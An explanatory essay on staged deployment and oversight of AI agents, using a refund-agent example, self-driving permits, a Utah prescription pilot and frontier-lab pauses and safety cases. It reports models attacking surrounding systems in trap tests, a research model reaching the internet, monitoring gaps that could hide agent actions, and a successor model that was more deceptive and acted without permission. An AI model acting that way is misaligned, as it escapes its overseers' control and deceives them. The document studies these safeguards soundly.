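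| Human checks | Every refund, before payment | A random 2%, after payment | A random 2%, plus every refund above $200 |
| Evidence needed to leave | 3,000 reviews without a serious error, over at least 30 days | 30,000 sampled refunds without a serious error | None, as this is the last stage |
| Event that forces a return | Any payment without approval stops the agent | Four serious errors found in five days, or a new model | The same as in stage two |

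The evidence requirements get stricter as the agent's authority grows. In Tuan and Sanyal's scheme for certifying agents, each higher level of autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. They present this as a design rule and don't derive the right number of scenarios or pass marks, which depend on how much harm an error does.

### From full review to a sample

By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 reviews find no serious errors, the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The reviews cost $18,000 at $6 each and could be done in three days, but the shop spreads them over a month to include some unusual days. It also has to count a bad proposal as an error even if an employee rejects it. If employees notice only 60% of serious errors, the bound rises to 0.17%.

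In stage two, employees check a sample of 200 of the 10,000 daily refunds. If 0.1% of refunds contain a serious error, the agent makes ten such errors a day, and the sample includes one every five days on average. The shop needs to check about 3,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which takes 15 days, and the agent makes about 150 errors in that time.

The figure of 150 doesn't depend on the error rate or the number of refunds. If the shop samples a share s of refunds, it misses each error with probability 1 − s, so it misses all of E errors with probability (1 − s)^E. Setting this to 5% gives E of about 3/s, which is 150 when s is 2%. A worse agent reaches 150 errors sooner, but the shop still expects to miss about as many errors before it finds one as it would with a better agent.

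| Share sampled | Cost per day | Days to find a first error (95% chance) | Errors by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $600 | 30 | 300 |
| 2% | $1,200 | 15 | 150 |
| 10% | $6,000 | 3 | 30 |

One error in the sample doesn't mean that the agent has got worse. Even at a steady error rate of 0.1%, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one error in any five days, so a shop that went back to stage one after every error would hardly ever leave it. Four or more errors in five days would happen only about 2% of the time at that rate. If a faulty update raised the rate to 1%, the sample would contain at least four errors in 99% of five-day periods. The shop would typically find the fourth after two days, by which time the agent would have made 200 errors.

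The shop also has to be able to return to human review. Reviewing all 10,000 refunds would take 313 people, and if the shop dismissed its 31 reviewers after stage one, it couldn't review even 1,000. It therefore has to keep enough trained staff to review a smaller volume, and tell customers that the other refunds will be delayed.

### What a cap or a delay saves

A cap limits what each error costs, and a reversal period lets the shop cancel payments it made recently. Suppose the shop finds its first error on day 15, after 150 wrong payments, and that every thief asked for the largest refund the agent could pay:

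| Arrangement | Largest loss |
| --- | --- |
| $200 cap | $30,000 |
| $200 cap, money leaves after five days | $20,000 |
| $50 cap | $7,500 |
| $50 cap, money leaves after five days | $5,000 |

The five-day delay lets the shop stop the last 50 wrong payments only if it can identify them. If they all followed a failure of the code service, the shop can find them in minutes by searching the logs. If they have nothing visible in common, employees would have to check 50,000 pending refunds, which would cost $300,000 and save at most $10,000. The delay would also make honest customers wait five days for their money.

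A lower cap also costs money. If 3,000 of the daily refunds exceed $50, having employees handle them at $6 each costs $270,000 over the 15 days and saves at most $22,500. A lower cap makes more sense when the shop fears a sudden fault. If an update made the agent pay every claimant the maximum, the shop would lose up to $2 million a day with a $200 cap and up to $500,000 with a $50 cap.

### Self-driving cars

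Fatal crashes are so rare that developers of self-driving cars could never have demonstrated an acceptable death rate before putting cars on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

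Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries. Early stages can therefore test for injuries while limits on where and when the cars drive reduce the risk of deaths. Waymo reported about 127 million driverless miles as of September 2025. That was more than enough to compare injuries, but less than half of what RAND's calculation requires for deaths, even if none occur. By then, Waymo had been carrying paying passengers for years.

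California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits but let it continue testing with safety drivers. The state could return Cruise to an earlier stage, and Cruise couldn't overrule the decision. In the refund example, however, the shop decides whether the agent has to leave stage two, and the shop profits from that stage.

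### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has applied a similar scheme to an AI system in medicine. TechTarget reports that the company Doctronic has been running a trial there since January 2026. Its system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

Healthesystems describes three phases over 12 months in Utah's pilot of autonomous prescription renewals. A physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same thresholds and adds that the system must refer complex cases to clinicians. But according to Medical Economics (2026), physicians review the first 250 decisions *in each drug class*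 before the system may act alone in that class.

If the first 250 patients were split equally among ten drug classes, each class would get only 25 reviews, and 25 reviews with no disagreements are consistent with an error rate as high as 11%. With 250 such reviews per class, that upper limit falls to about 1.2%. Completing 250 reviews shouldn't be enough to pass, since a system can reach that number with no disagreements or with 30.

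Early results are fairly good but don't yet support unreviewed renewals. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 250 requests would produce 180 recommendations and about 16 disagreements. Some disagreements may reflect caution or a difference of opinion, and a physician can also agree with a wrong recommendation. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so it helps that the state has started an independent review.

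Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports the state's reply that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This addresses the concern about phase one, but not whether 250 reviews are enough to end it. The trial was still in its first phase in August, more than halfway through its planned year. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examined whether to require the system to consult a patient's existing health record, which would change the information available to the system as well as who checks it.

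### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI varies a model's authority by user as well as over time. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to then extend those features to people doing defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

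The evidence for releasing Astra came mostly from comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though Astra may have recognised the traps.

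Restricting access makes sense when the danger is a malicious user, because 8.5% of malicious requests still got past the model's refusals and restriction reduces the number of people who can make them. It does less to prevent actions the user didn't ask for, since an agent can also overstep when working for a trusted tester. OpenAI addresses those actions through training and monitors that interrupt the agent. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action before the agent continues, but a task running through a customer's software stops.

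### Pausing and resuming

A developer can also return a model to an earlier stage before the public uses it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which employees had limited access to a model for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

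After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. The new requirements included:

- stronger isolation for any program that a model writes;
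- networks in which one break-in isn't enough to reach the internet;
- monitoring of all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Work therefore stops when staff are uncertain, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

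OpenAI restarted its largest delayed training run on 28 August. Within a month, another research model had reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that take more effort may remain.

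*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and judged whether it had met them.

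In November, OpenAI described a general scheme with three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Training happens without live internet access, and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour as the model gains access.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A delay can give safety work time to catch up, but the passage of six weeks doesn't show that it has. The delay becomes a stage only if there is also a stated requirement for what the developer must show before training begins.

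### Safety cases

Someone who decides whether an agent may advance needs to see how the evidence fits together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. For stage two of the refund agent, it might claim that payments to the wrong person will cost at most $2,000 a day on average, because:

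- the permission layer refuses any payment above $200, as a proof and tests of the layer show;
- the agent pays the wrong person in at most 0.1% of cases, as 3,000 clean reviews suggest;
- the chain's customers make similar claims to those in the reviews, as a comparison of the two groups shows.

Ten errors a day at $200 each cost $2,000 a day. Setting out the argument this way shows that its weakest part is probably the third claim, because thieves may target the system once nobody reviews each payment. It also shows which parts a change would undermine. For example, a new model would invalidate the second claim but not the proof about the permission layer.

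On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that goal "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to predict. In 2024, the UK AISI similarly warned against expecting high confidence from the first sketches of AI safety cases, since crucial details depended on unsettled scientific questions.

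Bu Shuqing's Chinese report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's process would work. The training team makes a case covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in that case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

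The dissenting report is a useful addition, because people who want to start a run have little reason to look for problems with it. But everyone with a veto works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident even when the attempt fails. He considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts it would be enough for much more advanced systems.

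These proposals address the largest developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes companies that build products on someone else's model, so the supplier of an agent that handles refunds would need a separate reason to write a safety case.

### Three objections to stages

**Evidence about one model does not carry over to its successor.** OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, yet later that month it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the new model was more deceptive about its own actions and more likely to proceed without permission. A shop that had moved Astra to stage two and installed the successor automatically would have been relying on evidence about a different model.

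The refund chain can afford to repeat stage one whenever the supplier updates the model. Each repeat takes 3,000 reviews and costs $18,000, or six cents per refund if updates are monthly, and the old version can keep working during the reviews. Stage two is harder to repeat because 30,000 samples take 150 days at 200 a day. The agent never reaches stage three unless the supplier leaves a version unchanged for five months. The chain could finish stage two in 30 days by sampling 10% of refunds, but checking would then cost $6,000 a day.

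A company that waits for evidence at each stage can lose customers to a competitor that skips stages. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company gave this as a reason for common standards. Under OpenAI's November proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. The first test would be whether they can reliably monitor the model.

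Common thresholds would remove much of the advantage of skipping a stage, but each company would have to trust that the others were complying. One measure OpenAI proposes is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. It also reports that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. The barrier is mainly institutional, though agreeing on a comparable measure is partly a technical problem.

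**Rare severe failures may appear only at full scale.** A failure that happens once in a million refunds has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 reviews. At 10,000 refunds a day, the chain would have one about every 100 days. Some failures happen only when many agents run at once, as in the Hugging Face attack, so a small stage can't produce them however long it lasts.

Stages can limit how many people the first of these failures harms, though they don't prevent it. A supplier with 1,000 customers could send an update to ten of them, then to 100, then to everyone. If the update contains a fault that shows up within a day, it harms ten customers instead of 1,000. But this works only if the supplier waits longer between stages than the fault takes to appear. If the update leaks addresses and victims discover the resulting fraud three months later, a supplier that widens its release every week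 will have sent the update to all 1,000 customers before the first complaint.
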